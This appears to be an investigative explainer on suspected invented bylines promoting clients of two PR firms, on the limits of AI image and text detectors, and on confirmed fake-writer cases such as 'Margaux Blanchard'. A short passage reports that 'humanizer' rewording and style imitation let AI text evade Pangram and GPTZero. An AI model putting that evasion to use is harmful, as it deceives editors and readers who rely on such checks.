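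Press Gazette also reported that the token never launched and that investors never got refunds. The first claim is wrong if it means that buyers received no tokens. According to *Gladius escapes fines for unregistered ICO after self reporting to the SEC*, a summary of the SEC order by the law firm Proskauer, Gladius distributed the tokens about six months before reporting itself to the SEC. The claim about refunds may well be right. When Gladius closed, many buyers were unsure what had happened to their refunds, and The Next Web was still waiting for a co-founder to say whether the company had paid any.

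According to the corrected dates, the 2017 articles appeared while the start-up was raising money. Its failure two years later doesn't show that the writers knew it was unsound, but an article published during the sale was worth far more to the company than one published afterwards. The articles' exact dates would help establish whether they were connected to Dakner's contract. An article from before September 2017 could not have resulted from the contract, while a cluster of articles just after it would strengthen the evidence for a connection.

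Other people also wrote about Gladius, so a single article about it is unremarkable. During the dispute over whether internet providers should treat all traffic equally, Brett (2017) wrote in the trade publication Enterprise Times that Gladius's approach was attractive "if proven". Chance is a less likely explanation for four writers whom nobody can find all promoting a company with 1,700 token buyers. However, Press Gazette may have found some of them by searching for articles about Gladius, which would partly explain the overlap.

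### Why an article can be worth more than an advertisement

Readers learn little from praise in an advertisement because they expect it, but praise from an independent writer is informative because the writer could have said something else.

Suppose, for illustration, that an independent writer would recommend 60 in 100 sound projects and 20 in 100 unsound ones. A recommendation then triples the odds that a project is sound, so a reader who had given it a one-in-four chance should raise that to one in two. If the project secretly arranged the article, the recommendation would have appeared whether or not the project was sound, and the reader should have stayed at one in four. The promoter benefits from the reader's unwarranted confidence. MarketAcross tells prospective clients that public relations establishes credibility and attracts investors, which is the legitimate version of this argument.

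An article can also stay online for years, while an advertisement disappears when the client stops paying. The client can put the publication's logo on its own website too. In 2018 Facebook and Google barred advertisements for ICOs, so promoters lost two of the largest places to advertise, but they could still publish in contributor sections.

Articles can also help a client's position in search results, and InboundJunction now sells them partly for their effect on chatbots. In InboundJunction's *Visibility in all the right AI conversations*, a strategist at the security company Hoxhunt credits the firm with making Hoxhunt more prominent in AI-generated answers. A chatbot's user might absorb an article's claims without seeing its byline.

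The audience figures that the firms publish are a poor measure of this value. MarketAcross claims an "online readership" of 3.12 billion for 167 articles about the blockchain company Avalanche, or nearly 19 million readers per article. The total is plausible only as the combined audience of the websites involved. InboundJunction's figure of three million impressions for Akeyless is lower, at about 26,000 per media hit, but impressions don't measure how many people read the articles or bought anything.

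### When promoters have to disclose payment

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse a product to disclose clearly any connection with the seller, such as payment, that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. Under securities law, which is stricter, anyone who publicises a security in return for direct or indirect payment from its issuer must disclose both the payment and the amount. The SEC warned in November 2017, during the Gladius sale, that this rule could apply to people promoting ICOs.

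British consumer law prohibits businesses from paying for editorial coverage of their products unless the coverage makes the payment clear, and the advertising code requires advertisements to be recognisable as such. Britain extended its rules on financial promotions to most cryptocurrencies in October 2023, but nearly all the articles in question predate the change.

These rules do not prevent companies from hiring publicists or publicists from suggesting stories. A writer who accepts a suggestion and receives nothing from the client or its agents normally has no payment to disclose. The legal position of an article therefore depends on who paid whom, which nobody has established for the eight writers. The SEC's case against Gladius was about the company's failure to register its tokens and included no allegations against the writers or the public relations firms.

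### The firms' reply

Elizur answered Press Gazette in May on behalf of the firms. He said that InboundJunction works with hundreds of clients and with thousands of contacts at news agencies, media brokers and other providers. He gave as examples Haro, which passes journalists' requests for comment to possible sources, and WhitePress, a marketplace for sponsored articles. He said that the firm employs no journalists and denied that its staff run any of the profiles in question. He also said that the firm holds no personal contact details for the writers and that any activity connected with them appeared to be years old.

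Elizur also disclosed that InboundJunction is suing two former employees over allegations including breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and fraud. He asked Press Gazette to consider this when judging the reliability of any information they provided and their motives for providing it. Harrison Dupré's Futurism article quoted the denial but left out the litigation, which readers needed to weigh the accusation fairly.

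Before the September report, Press Gazette emailed Dakner, Mor and both firms. The reply that PPC Land attributes to Elizur repeats nearly every point in the May statement. It doesn't cover the case studies or Gladius, and no fuller answer seems to have followed.

The denial covers only employees. If InboundJunction bought placements through a broker, its staff might never have known who wrote them, and a freelancer or an outside agency could have run the profiles. The statement does not explain the address on Kuznetsov's website. "Years ago" is also not quite right for all of the writers, since Jackson and Kuznetsov were both publishing in 2025.

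The litigation is a good reason to be careful with anything a former employee may have told Press Gazette, including the choice of names. It matters less for the archived website, the Benzinga tags and the case studies, which anyone can examine without trusting the tipster. Press Gazette has not identified its source, and Elizur did not accuse the former employees of running the profiles.

### Benefit, payment and control

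Clients of the two firms received favourable articles from writers nobody can find. This could have happened in several ways. The writers may have been real freelances who wanted easy stories and accepted whatever publicists sent them. The firms or their clients may have paid them. A broker may have sold these firms and others placements under names it controlled. Or someone working for the firms, as an employee or contractor, may have run some of the bylines.

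The evidence of a link is stronger for some of the eight writers than for others. For Kuznetsov and Jackson, some working relationship with the firms is more likely than coincidence, because the address and the tags point to the firms themselves and not just to popular coins. InboundJunction claimed Williamson's and Tkatchuk's coverage as its own success. The only evidence for Pepijn is one article about Gladius and a location in a country with thousands of technology businesses, and for Snyder there is only the location.

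Even proof of payment would not establish who wrote the articles. Login records from the sites' contributor systems would be more informative. If "Joe Liebkind" and "Luis Aureliano" had regularly submitted their articles from the same computer, it would be difficult to keep treating them as two journalists who had come to admire Gladius independently.

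## What the pictures and texts show about AI

An image detector rated the current portraits of two of the eight writers, Nikolai Kuznetsov and Reuben Jackson, as fully AI-generated. These ratings are almost all the evidence of AI in the case. Nobody has published a test of the writers' articles, and many are too old for a chatbot to have written.

### The portraits

Waugh reported in May that Identifai, a platform for detecting AI-made images and video, had rated Kuznetsov's profile picture 100% AI-generated. Early pictures printed with his articles appear to show a different man, who seems to be a real person now living in the Netherlands. Press Gazette contacted this man but had not received a reply when it published. Kuznetsov's Muck Rack page also has a picture that isn't AI-generated.

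The change of face is more suspicious than the use of AI. Many real people buy AI headshots generated from their own selfies, and a detector would correctly classify those pictures as fully AI-generated. But such a headshot should still look like its owner. If the old and new portraits show different men, at least one of them isn't Kuznetsov. The man in the Netherlands might be the original author, whose profile later got an AI-generated portrait, or a stranger unconnected to the articles. An answer from him could resolve more than another scan of the picture.

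Identifai also rated Jackson's picture on X fully AI-generated. Earlier pictures of him lack the hallmarks of AI, but Waugh doesn't say whether they show the same face as the new one. If they do, Jackson may have used AI to make a headshot of himself.

Identifai found no sign of AI in Luis Aureliano's portrait on Investing.com, scoring it 0%, but the picture closely resembles a chef who lives in Tel Aviv. An AI image detector doesn't identify the person in a photograph, so a stolen portrait would pass as easily as the writer's own. Waugh doesn't mention finding the same photograph elsewhere or asking the chef about it, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

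Joe Liebkind's portrait on Muck Rack and X appears to be a free-use photograph from the picture-sharing site Flickr. The same photograph has illustrated Wikipedia pages about the word "hipster". This is the clearest case of a portrait that probably shows somebody other than the writer, and anyone could have copied the photograph without using AI.

PPC Land describes picture evidence for Ralph Tkatchuk but not for the other three September journalists, Sadie Ann Williamson, Victor G Snyder and Daan Pepijn. Tkatchuk's picture strikingly resembles an American man who also works in IT. Press Gazette withheld the man's name to protect his privacy and could not tell whether he had agreed to the use of his picture. PPC Land mentions no detector result for Tkatchuk.

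Harrison Dupré wrote that each of the May four had either a likely AI-generated headshot or an easily traceable stock photo. This is wrong about Aureliano and makes the group look more uniform than it is. Two of the four portraits are probably synthetic. The other two, like Tkatchuk's, are suspected to be borrowed photographs of real people, which was possible long before AI image generators existed.

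Using a real person's identity can also make a false byline look more convincing. In AlgorithmWatch's *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, a journalist in Berlin describes finding their identity on a site full of automatically generated articles. The site had taken the identities of at least nine other people, including another journalist, a chef and a hairdresser. Verifying a byline therefore requires asking the person whether they wrote the articles, as well as checking that the name and face are theirs.

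### How an image detector reaches a score

Developers build an image detector by training a neural network to tell camera pictures from AI-generated ones, using a large collection of pictures whose origins they know. The network learns patterns that people rarely notice, such as the noise a camera's sensor leaves across a photograph, or regularities a generator leaves among neighbouring pixels. The network then scores each new picture, and the detector labels it AI-generated if the score is above a threshold the developers chose.

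A score of 100% means that the picture's patterns closely match those of the generated pictures, not that the detector is always right. Judging its accuracy would require Identifai's error rates for small profile pictures, preferably ones that a social network had cropped and compressed, since compression can destroy the finest patterns. Waugh doesn't give any error rates. Heavy retouching with AI tools might also raise the score of a genuine photograph.

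Checking pictures by eye is unreliable. In a 2022 experiment, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from synthetic ones. They got about 48% right, slightly worse than guessing. Another group, with some training, got 59% right. Image generators have improved since then. If Press Gazette judged by eye that Jackson's older pictures were genuine, that judgement is weak evidence by itself.

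The age of a picture can be more informative. Convincing synthetic faces became easy for the public to get in 2019, when the website This Person Does Not Exist began showing a new one each time the page loaded. Any portrait printed with Kuznetsov's first articles, in 2015, was therefore almost certainly a photograph. Archived copies of his profiles might show when the synthetic face replaced any earlier photograph. Someone using a stranger's photograph would have a reason to switch, because a reverse image search can trace a copied photograph but not a newly generated face, and so would a real person who had grown nervous about appearing online.

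### Which articles AI could have written

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but an article from 2021 or early 2022 could also be machine-written. Developers had been able to use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that could produce fluent paragraphs, since 2020. Some companies then built marketing tools on it, though few writers had them. The chance that an article from 2017 was machine-written is negligible, because software at the time could fill in templates or swap synonyms in an existing article but couldn't compose a coherent case for a new crypto token.

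Four of the writers have articles about the failed start-up Gladius under their names, and the likely dates make it almost certain that people rather than AI wrote them. VentureBeat reports that Gladius's co-founder started the company in July 2017, and the news site crypto.news gave 1 November 2017 as the opening day of the public token sale. Pepijn's article supporting the token dates from 2017, so it must come from the second half of that year. Tkatchuk's article for CIO also can't be earlier than July 2017, and it probably appeared before the sale ended in December. The same reasoning applies to the articles by Liebkind and Aureliano.

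Williamson was publishing by 2018. VentureBeat published *NFTs and the creator economy are on a collision course*, a guest article under her byline, on 29 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. It includes comments from an executive at Lightricks, which makes photo and video apps. A language model could have drafted the paragraphs around the comments, but somebody still had to get them from an interview or a publicist.

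| Writer | What the dates show | Could AI have written the articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Kuznetsov | Published from 2015 to 2025 | The latest ones, but not the early ones |
| Reuben Jackson | Wrote for TheStreet until January 2025 | The latest ones |
| Luis Aureliano | Stopped in about 2022 | Very unlikely for most of them |
| Joe Liebkind | Stopped in about 2020 | Almost certainly not |
| Sadie Ann Williamson | Active by 2018, and still publishing in May 2022 | Unlikely for the dated ones |
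| Ralph Tkatchuk | Promoted Gladius, probably in late 2017 | Not the Gladius article |
| Victor G Snyder | Joined Newsweek's forum in April 2022 and wrote about getting through 2023 | Possibly the later ones |
| Daan Pepijn | Promoted Gladius in late 2017 | Not the Gladius article |

Much of the May group's work dates from the ICO boom of 2016 to 2019. Muck Rack lists more than 600 articles by Aureliano and Liebkind alone, almost all from before ChatGPT. If neither Aureliano nor Liebkind exists, someone else wrote those articles or paid somebody to write them.

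Jackson's and Kuznetsov's articles are the most likely to include machine-written work because both were still publishing in 2025. Waugh doesn't say how many of Jackson's articles for TheStreet appeared after ChatGPT's release. Tkatchuk's coverage of the security company Memcyco may also be recent enough to have been written with help from AI.

Neither Waugh's May report nor PPC Land's account of the September report mentions running any article through a text detector. In a separate investigation of questionable experts, Press Gazette did report that a travel writer's portrait and most of her blog posts were AI-generated. Readers can sometimes recognize AI-written text without a detector. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes a company whose articles contained contradictions of the kind that unedited AI writing produces.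 Nobody has reported similar contradictions in the eight writers' articles.

### How a text detector works

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained several text detectors of their own in the usual way. They had language models rewrite abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers, that a journal had published between 2009 and 2018. Then they further trained an existing small language model on pairs of texts, one human and one rewritten, so that it learned to tell the two apart.

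The trained model gives each text a score, and the researchers had to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI. They ran the detector on human-written abstracts that were not in its training data and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer human abstracts but missed more AI text. Both kinds of error can be avoided only if the scores of human and AI texts don't overlap.

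Commercial detectors follow the same general approach with more data. Pangram, one of the best known, divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-written, and then labels the whole text (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). A text can therefore be labelled "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but they were wrong much more often if "mixed" also counted as an accusation. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting low-confidence ones raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

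### How often text detectors are wrong

The single accuracy figure that companies like to advertise depends on how much of the tested text is AI-written. *Pangram is good* (2026), a blog post recommending the product, points out that nobody knows this share outside an artificial test. The false-positive rate (the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags) and the false-negative rate (the share of AI texts that it misses) are more useful.

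Several independent tests have assessed AI text detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, compared commercial and free detectors. It used 1,992 human passages of six types, including news articles, and equivalents written by four language models, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on human writing, AI writing from simple prompts, and AI imitations of particular authors. The human sample was 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

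*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a smaller sample of 200 human texts, including news articles, and 200 texts from recent models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015. Nakajima and Mizuno also sent Pangram 5,000 abstracts written by people and 400 rewritten by each of 23 models.

| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
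|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram: almost none of the medium and long passages | Pangram: almost none of the medium and long passages |
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero: 0 of 495; Originality.ai: 19 (3.8%) | At most 0.7% with simple prompts, many more with imitated styles |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero: 0 of 200 | Pangram and GPTZero: 0 of 200 |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram and GPTZero: 0 of 306 | New abstracts: Pangram about 3%, GPTZero about 15% |
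| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram: 1 of 5,000 | Pangram: 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |

A detector that produces no false positives in a test may still produce some in use. A common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate after no errors in n trials at about 3/n. That limit is 0.6% for Epoch's test, 1.5% for *Synthetic Sources?* and 0.11% for Nakajima and Mizuno's larger sample.

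Free detectors can be less reliable. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the Chicago study, reports that open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Jabarian and Imas found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Someone who pastes an article by Jackson into the first free detector they find may learn nothing about whether AI wrote it.

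A flag from Pangram is thus strong evidence that AI had a part in the wording, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Pangram missed only 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Nakajima and Mizuno found a likely explanation by training their own detectors. The more two models differed in how often they used particular words, the worse a detector trained on one model's text did at catching the other's (a rank correlation of −0.85).

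Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If Jackson used a chatbot in 2023 or 2024, it would have been of roughly GPT-4's generation, so a tester would need a detector that somebody had recently checked against models of that age.

People can also evade detection deliberately, for example by using "humanizers", programs that reword AI text. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. Style imitation would be especially easy for anyone running an established byline, because they could give a chatbot hundreds of earlier articles as samples.

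### What a test of the articles could establish

People wrote the 2017 articles, so those articles would make a good control. A researcher could run Pangram on Kuznetsov's work from 2016 to 2019 and on his work from 2023 to 2025. Any flags in the older batch would be false positives, and their number would show how often the detector wrongly flags crypto journalism. The tests by Karr and colleagues and by Nakajima and Mizuno used scientific abstracts, so they did not measure this. A sharp rise in flags in the newer batch would suggest that some of it was written with AI.

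The researcher would need the text as the writer submitted it. Waugh found from archived pages that Investopedia appears to have rewritten one of Liebkind's articles to tone down its promotion of a coin. If an editor had used AI to rewrite a later article in this way, a detector could flag the editor's wording and lead people to suspect the writer.

Even a correct flag wouldn't show how much of the work AI did. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. So a freelancer who researched an article, drafted it in a second language and asked a chatbot to polish it could get the same label as someone who submitted an article generated from a one-line prompt.

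AI text would not show that the writer was invented, either. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes a real journalist whose name ended up on an AI reporter's work. The same could happen to an inactive freelance whose byline still helped get articles accepted. Any AI articles from 2024 would then carry a false byline, even though the person had existed and had written the earlier ones.

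### From a flagged portrait to an invented writer

How much a failed test should worry an editor depends on what share of contributors are invented to begin with. In a hypothetical example, a site has 1,000 contributors, 20 of them invented, and uses a test that catches 90% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones.

The test flags 18 of the 20 invented writers (90%) and 49 of the 980 real ones (5%), so only 18 of the 67 flagged, or 27%, are invented. Although the test sounds quite good, it flags mostly innocent people because real contributors vastly outnumber invented ones. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), published by Pangram itself, makes the same criticism of a competitor whose false-positive rate it put at 9.24%.

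A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. This is easily confused with the chance that a flagged text is human-written. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a romance-book community takes Pangram's advertised rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human-written. But if every book in the community were human-written, every flagged book would be too, however rare the flags were.

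Now suppose that the editor gives the 67 flagged contributors a second test with the same error rates, and that its errors are independent of the first test's. The second test catches about 16 of the 18 invented writers and wrongly flags two or three of the 49 real ones, so about 87% of the contributors who fail both tests are invented. Each failed test multiplies the odds that a contributor is invented by 18 (90% divided by 5%). The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 18 to 49 after the first failed test, and reach 324 to 49 after the second.

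The Press Gazette cases differ from this example because a tipster had named the four people from May, so they were not a random sample. If half of the people named in such tips were invented, about 95% of those who failed a single test of this quality would be invented. Much of the suspicion would then depend on the tipster's judgement.

An AI portrait is also a worse test than the one in the example, because Identifai makes errors and real people use AI portraits too. If 10% of the site's real contributors and 90% of its invented ones had AI portraits, even a flawless image detector would flag 98 real people and 18 invented ones. Only about 16% of those flagged would be invented.

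### When two warning signs share a cause

The rise from 27% to 87% depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes, but a portrait check and a check for a thin online profile may well make related ones. Someone who dislikes being visible online may choose a synthetic face and also post little about their life. A writer hiding freelance work from an employer would do the same, as would anyone using a pseudonym. In these cases both warning signs come from the same desire for privacy, so an editor who treats them as separate evidence is counting that desire twice.

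The effect can be large. In the example, half of the 49 wrongly flagged contributors might fail the second test, instead of 5%, because they are private people. About 16 invented writers and 24 or 25 real ones would then fail both tests, so only 40% of the people who failed both would be invented. If the second test flagged exactly the same people as the first, that proportion would stay at 27%.

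Running a second AI detector has a similar drawback. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of their 23 models and flagged a text if any detector did. If each detector had a 1% error rate and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would have flagged about 21% of human abstracts. They flagged 11.9%, because several detectors wrongly flagged some of the same abstracts. If two detectors agreed about Kuznetsov's portrait, a random error would be less likely, but an unusual photograph might mislead both. Their agreement also wouldn't rule out a real person with an AI headshot.

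A check that a private person could still pass, such as a search of a publisher's payment records, would be a more useful second test. No publisher has reported the result of such a check for Kuznetsov or Jackson, the two writers with apparently synthetic portraits.

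## Cases in which invented writers were confirmed

Since 2023, several publishers have admitted running articles by writers who were not the people they appeared to be. Nobody has admitted this about any of the eight writers in Press Gazette's reports. In some of the confirmed cases, an outsider deceived the editors, usually for a fee. In others, a publisher or its supplier made up the writers and deceived only the readers. The evidence in these cases goes well beyond unanswered messages and odd portraits, and gives some idea of what proof about the eight might look like.

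### "Margaux Blanchard"

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by "Margaux Blanchard", supposedly a freelance journalist. Business Insider published two personal essays in April, two days apart, one about working from home as a parent and one about having a first child at 45. SFGate, a Californian news site, published a feature on Disneyland superfans, and Wired published one about couples who had married inside video games such as Minecraft. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, ran an article on mental health services, and Cone, a British music and art magazine, ran one on streetwear. Index on Censorship published a piece about journalists in Guatemala and introduced Blanchard as a specialist in human rights, though none of the other articles that Tobitt catalogued was about human rights.

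Most of the articles quoted people with full names and jobs whom Press Gazette could not trace. Wired's article, for example, quoted a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago who was supposedly known for conducting ceremonies on Twitch and Discord. A fact-checker would have tried to contact this person, but Wired later admitted that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, which first-time contributors should generally get, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, a running list of mistakes and scandals. Other sites then repeated the story. Mashable called it a "charming feature" in a piece it has since replaced with an editor's note, according to Futurism's *Wired, Tired*.

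Wired became suspicious when Blanchard insisted on an unusual method of payment. Two weeks after publication, it replaced the article with a note stating that the piece didn't meet its editorial standards. The note left out any doubt about who wrote the article, so editors elsewhere would have learned little from it. Blanchard kept pitching and linked to the SFGate feature as a sample of earlier work.

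At the start of August, Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new publication devoted to long reported features. It was about Gravemont, a disused mining town in rural Colorado where death investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the email sounded like ChatGPT, though the idea would otherwise have been perfect for Dispatch. He couldn't find Gravemont online and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself", and claimed to have pieced the story together from a retired pathologist, a former miner and public records requests.

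Furedi asked to see the records requests. Blanchard ignored this and proposed spending five to seven days in Gravemont, a town that does not exist, for a fee of $670 (about £500). The fee would hardly have covered such a trip. On 15 August Furedi accused Blanchard of publishing fabricated stories and got no answer.

He had also alerted Press Gazette, which began contacting the other publications. Business Insider took down both essays within two and a half hours of hearing from Press Gazette on 19 August. Cone removed its article the same day, and Index began removing its own. SFGate replaced the Disneyland feature with an editor's note, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. Naked Politics left its article online while it investigated, then withdrew it because nobody could trace the experts.

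The finding that the writer's identity was false is firmer than the finding that AI wrote the articles. *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) reproduces a memo in which Business Insider's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff that a contributor had "misrepresented their identity". Wired called its article an AI fabrication, and Index said its own "appears to have been written by AI", but a person could also have invented the mining town. Nobody has publicly identified whoever was behind the name.

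The likely motive was money, although the sums were small. Press Gazette confirmed that Index and Naked Politics had both paid, and the Naked Politics fee was £75. Business Insider reportedly pays about $230 for a commission. Wired's fees for long narrative features start at around $2,500, but it's unclear whether this article would have qualified. Even the smaller fees might have been worth the effort for somebody who could produce an article in a few minutes with a chatbot.

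### Business Insider's other essays

After the Blanchard essays, Business Insider reviewed tens of thousands of records. On 2 September 2025 it removed 38 more essays and told staff that it had tightened its verification procedures. Tobitt's list gives 38 as the total, but the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*, reported that all 38 had appeared under bylines other than Blanchard's, which makes the total 40 with Blanchard's two. The site also took down the author pages of 19 people, including Blanchard.

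The essays were all first-person accounts of the writer's life, for which Business Insider pays $200 to $300, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. The earliest dated from April 2024, so Business Insider had been publishing suspect essays for well over a year.

Anyone who compared the essays published under the name "Nate Giovanni" could have noticed that they gave conflicting accounts of his life. In December 2024 he wrote that he had two teenage daughters and a small son. In March 2025 he had two sons, aged eight and nine. In May he said that he and his wife had spent two years travelling the world as house-sitters, and he listed London among the countries they had visited. By July he had given up teaching English and lost a job at a failed start-up.

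Some photographs did not show what the writers claimed. One writer claimed to have bought a house near Houston in 2019 for $245,000, but The Daily Beast traced the photograph to a newly built home in Dallas, on sale that summer for $379,000. Pictures of the supposed interior had appeared months earlier in a Facebook group based in Kenya. Another contributor sent in a family photograph that a British newspaper had already printed with a different man's essay.

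Giovanni's essays can't all be true, so whoever wrote them was not the person described in them, even if Giovanni turns out to be a real name. This is better evidence than any available about the eight writers, because it doesn't depend on anyone failing to reply.

The 38 essays are not a count of invented writers, because Heller's memo attributed their removal to concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity", which would also cover a real person who made up an anecdote. The published author mentioned earlier told the Washington Post that he hadn't written for any platform and that his email account had recently been "compromised". But a link to the essay had been posted from his X account in August, and the post disappeared after the newspaper contacted him, according to the extract in Roush. He may have written the essay and regretted it, or somebody else may have controlled his accounts.

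In another case, a reporter had been emailing a supposed author at a Gmail address. A real academic with that name then wrote from an academic address to say that the Gmail account had nothing to do with them. When the newspaper asked the Gmail user about this, the user replied with a joke about AI generating a lost Proust novel. Someone had apparently borrowed the academic's name, and a search for it would have reassured an editor.

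The number of people involved is also unclear. The Washington Post linked Blanchard to the purported author of one of the 38 essays and suggested there might be a wider scheme. If so, a few people could have been behind many of the 19 author pages.

Nobody has established that AI wrote the essays. Business Insider had not determined whether it did, and The Daily Beast's detection software did not rate the texts as word-for-word AI. The detector tests showed that such software can miss AI-written text, but a person could also have written the essays for the money, such as $230 for one about a retirement village.

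### The Mississippi Free Press column

On 7 April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column under the byline "Joseph Wales" about the harm that gig work does to communities. The writer claimed to have freelanced for nine years, lately from home in rural West Virginia, and to have two daughters who waited for ice cream when a client paid late. The writer also described memories of sitting on front porches in the Mississippi Delta. The writer quoted no interviewees and referred to research without naming the studies, so an editor had little to check in the text itself.

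Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, told readers that he became suspicious only when the writer sent an invoice in a different name. This could have been innocent, since some freelancers bill through a company or a relative, but the social media links in the writer's emails were all dead or had never existed. Edwards then searched for the name together with a company on the writer's résumé and found another editor who had dealt with the same person and discovered the deception before publishing anything. The writer's portrait was also AI-generated.

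Edwards looked through other recent submissions from new writers and found a batch that he judged to be AI-generated columns by fake authors, apparently from outside the United States. None had run. He also pulled three columns he had planned to publish. The Wales column's page is still online, with a note in place of the text.

Edwards concluded that AI wrote the column but doesn't explain how he knew. He dismisses AI detectors as unreliable, but given the test results above, one of the best commercial ones would have been worth trying.

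The section also accepts unpaid writers. If "Wales" had not asked for payment in the September case, Edwards would have had no invoice to notice, and the column would probably still be online.

### Victoria Goldiee

Victoria Goldiee's case is often listed alongside Blanchard's, but the best evidence in it is of fabricated interviews. In late September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, the executive editor of the Toronto online magazine The Local, asked freelancers for stories about the privatisation of health care. Goldiee proposed one about "membership medicine" and had apparently already interviewed several people, including a well-known Toronto doctor. After The Local decided to commission the story, Hune-Brown asked the doctor, who had never heard of Goldiee. Goldiee also claimed to write a newsletter for the Canadian magazine The Walrus, which denied it.

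Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in Goldiee's published articles. A law professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland had not spoken to Goldiee, though she thought the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". The design magazine Dwell had run an article about neglected corners of the home that quoted ten leading designers and architects. One of them denied giving an interview, as did representatives of two others. A fourth could not remember being interviewed but was happy with the quotation. Outrider, a non-profit publication, had run an article on climate memes that quoted a communications professor but called her a professor of psychology. She had not talked to any reporter about that research.

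Hune-Brown and Goldiee arranged a video call, but ten minutes beforehand she switched it to voice only. When he asked where in Toronto she lived, she answered "Bloor", the name of a major street. She said that a personal assistant had talked to the doctor. When Hune-Brown brought up the Scottish professor, the line went quiet, and he realised that she had hung up.

Goldiee's online portfolio soon vanished, as did an X account in her name. The Guardian, Dwell, Outrider and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland all took down articles. PS, formerly PopSugar, had already removed two because they borrowed too heavily from other people's work, according to a former editor there. She told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor to ask her about Goldiee in a couple of months.

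However, some of the work seems genuine. An actor's publicist confirmed that a writer of that name had interviewed the actor for Vogue Philippines. Hune-Brown also found a clumsy but apparently heartfelt essay from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspected for a time that the name belonged to a content farm, but came to believe that Goldiee was a real writer who came from Nigeria or still lived there. The accounts of where she lived can't all be right, but nobody has shown that the name is false, so Goldiee doesn't count as a confirmed invented writer.

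Hune-Brown's method would also be worth trying with Sadie Ann Williamson's interviewees, because a flat denial from one of them would be far more informative than her silence.

### Publishers that made up their own writers

Publishers, unlike outsiders, don't have to get past an editor. Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three brothers, buys established websites and fills them with AI-generated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) counted many thousands of these articles a month in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. The company's sites include VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, which had covered space for three decades. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month across its sites. Former insiders told Futurism that the company had dismissed a large share of its human writers in 2024.

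Space Daily's "Dr. Katherine Chen" had supposedly designed spacecraft systems for fifteen years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and its "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly a researcher in aerospace medicine at the European Space Agency. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that the European Space Agency had no record of ever employing Whitfield. NASA declined to comment, but its website doesn't mention Chen.

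Press Gazette made the same kind of check with Deloitte about Williamson. In Whitfield's case, the company that ran the profiles also conceded that until May 2026 its sites had used bylines that "did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and added: "That was wrong." The employer's denial was therefore a good guide here, but one case can't establish how often such denials are right, and Futurism already had reasons to suspect the site.

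It was also easier to establish that text was AI-generated than in the cases involving outsiders. An article on Space Daily in April 2026 opened with a chatbot's announcement that it had all the verified sources it needed and would now write the article. Tobitt also cites the company's statement that AI tools still help with research and drafting and that human editors approve the results. Futurism found articles that appeared to be entirely AI-generated under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Some were personal essays, and it is unclear whose experiences they described.

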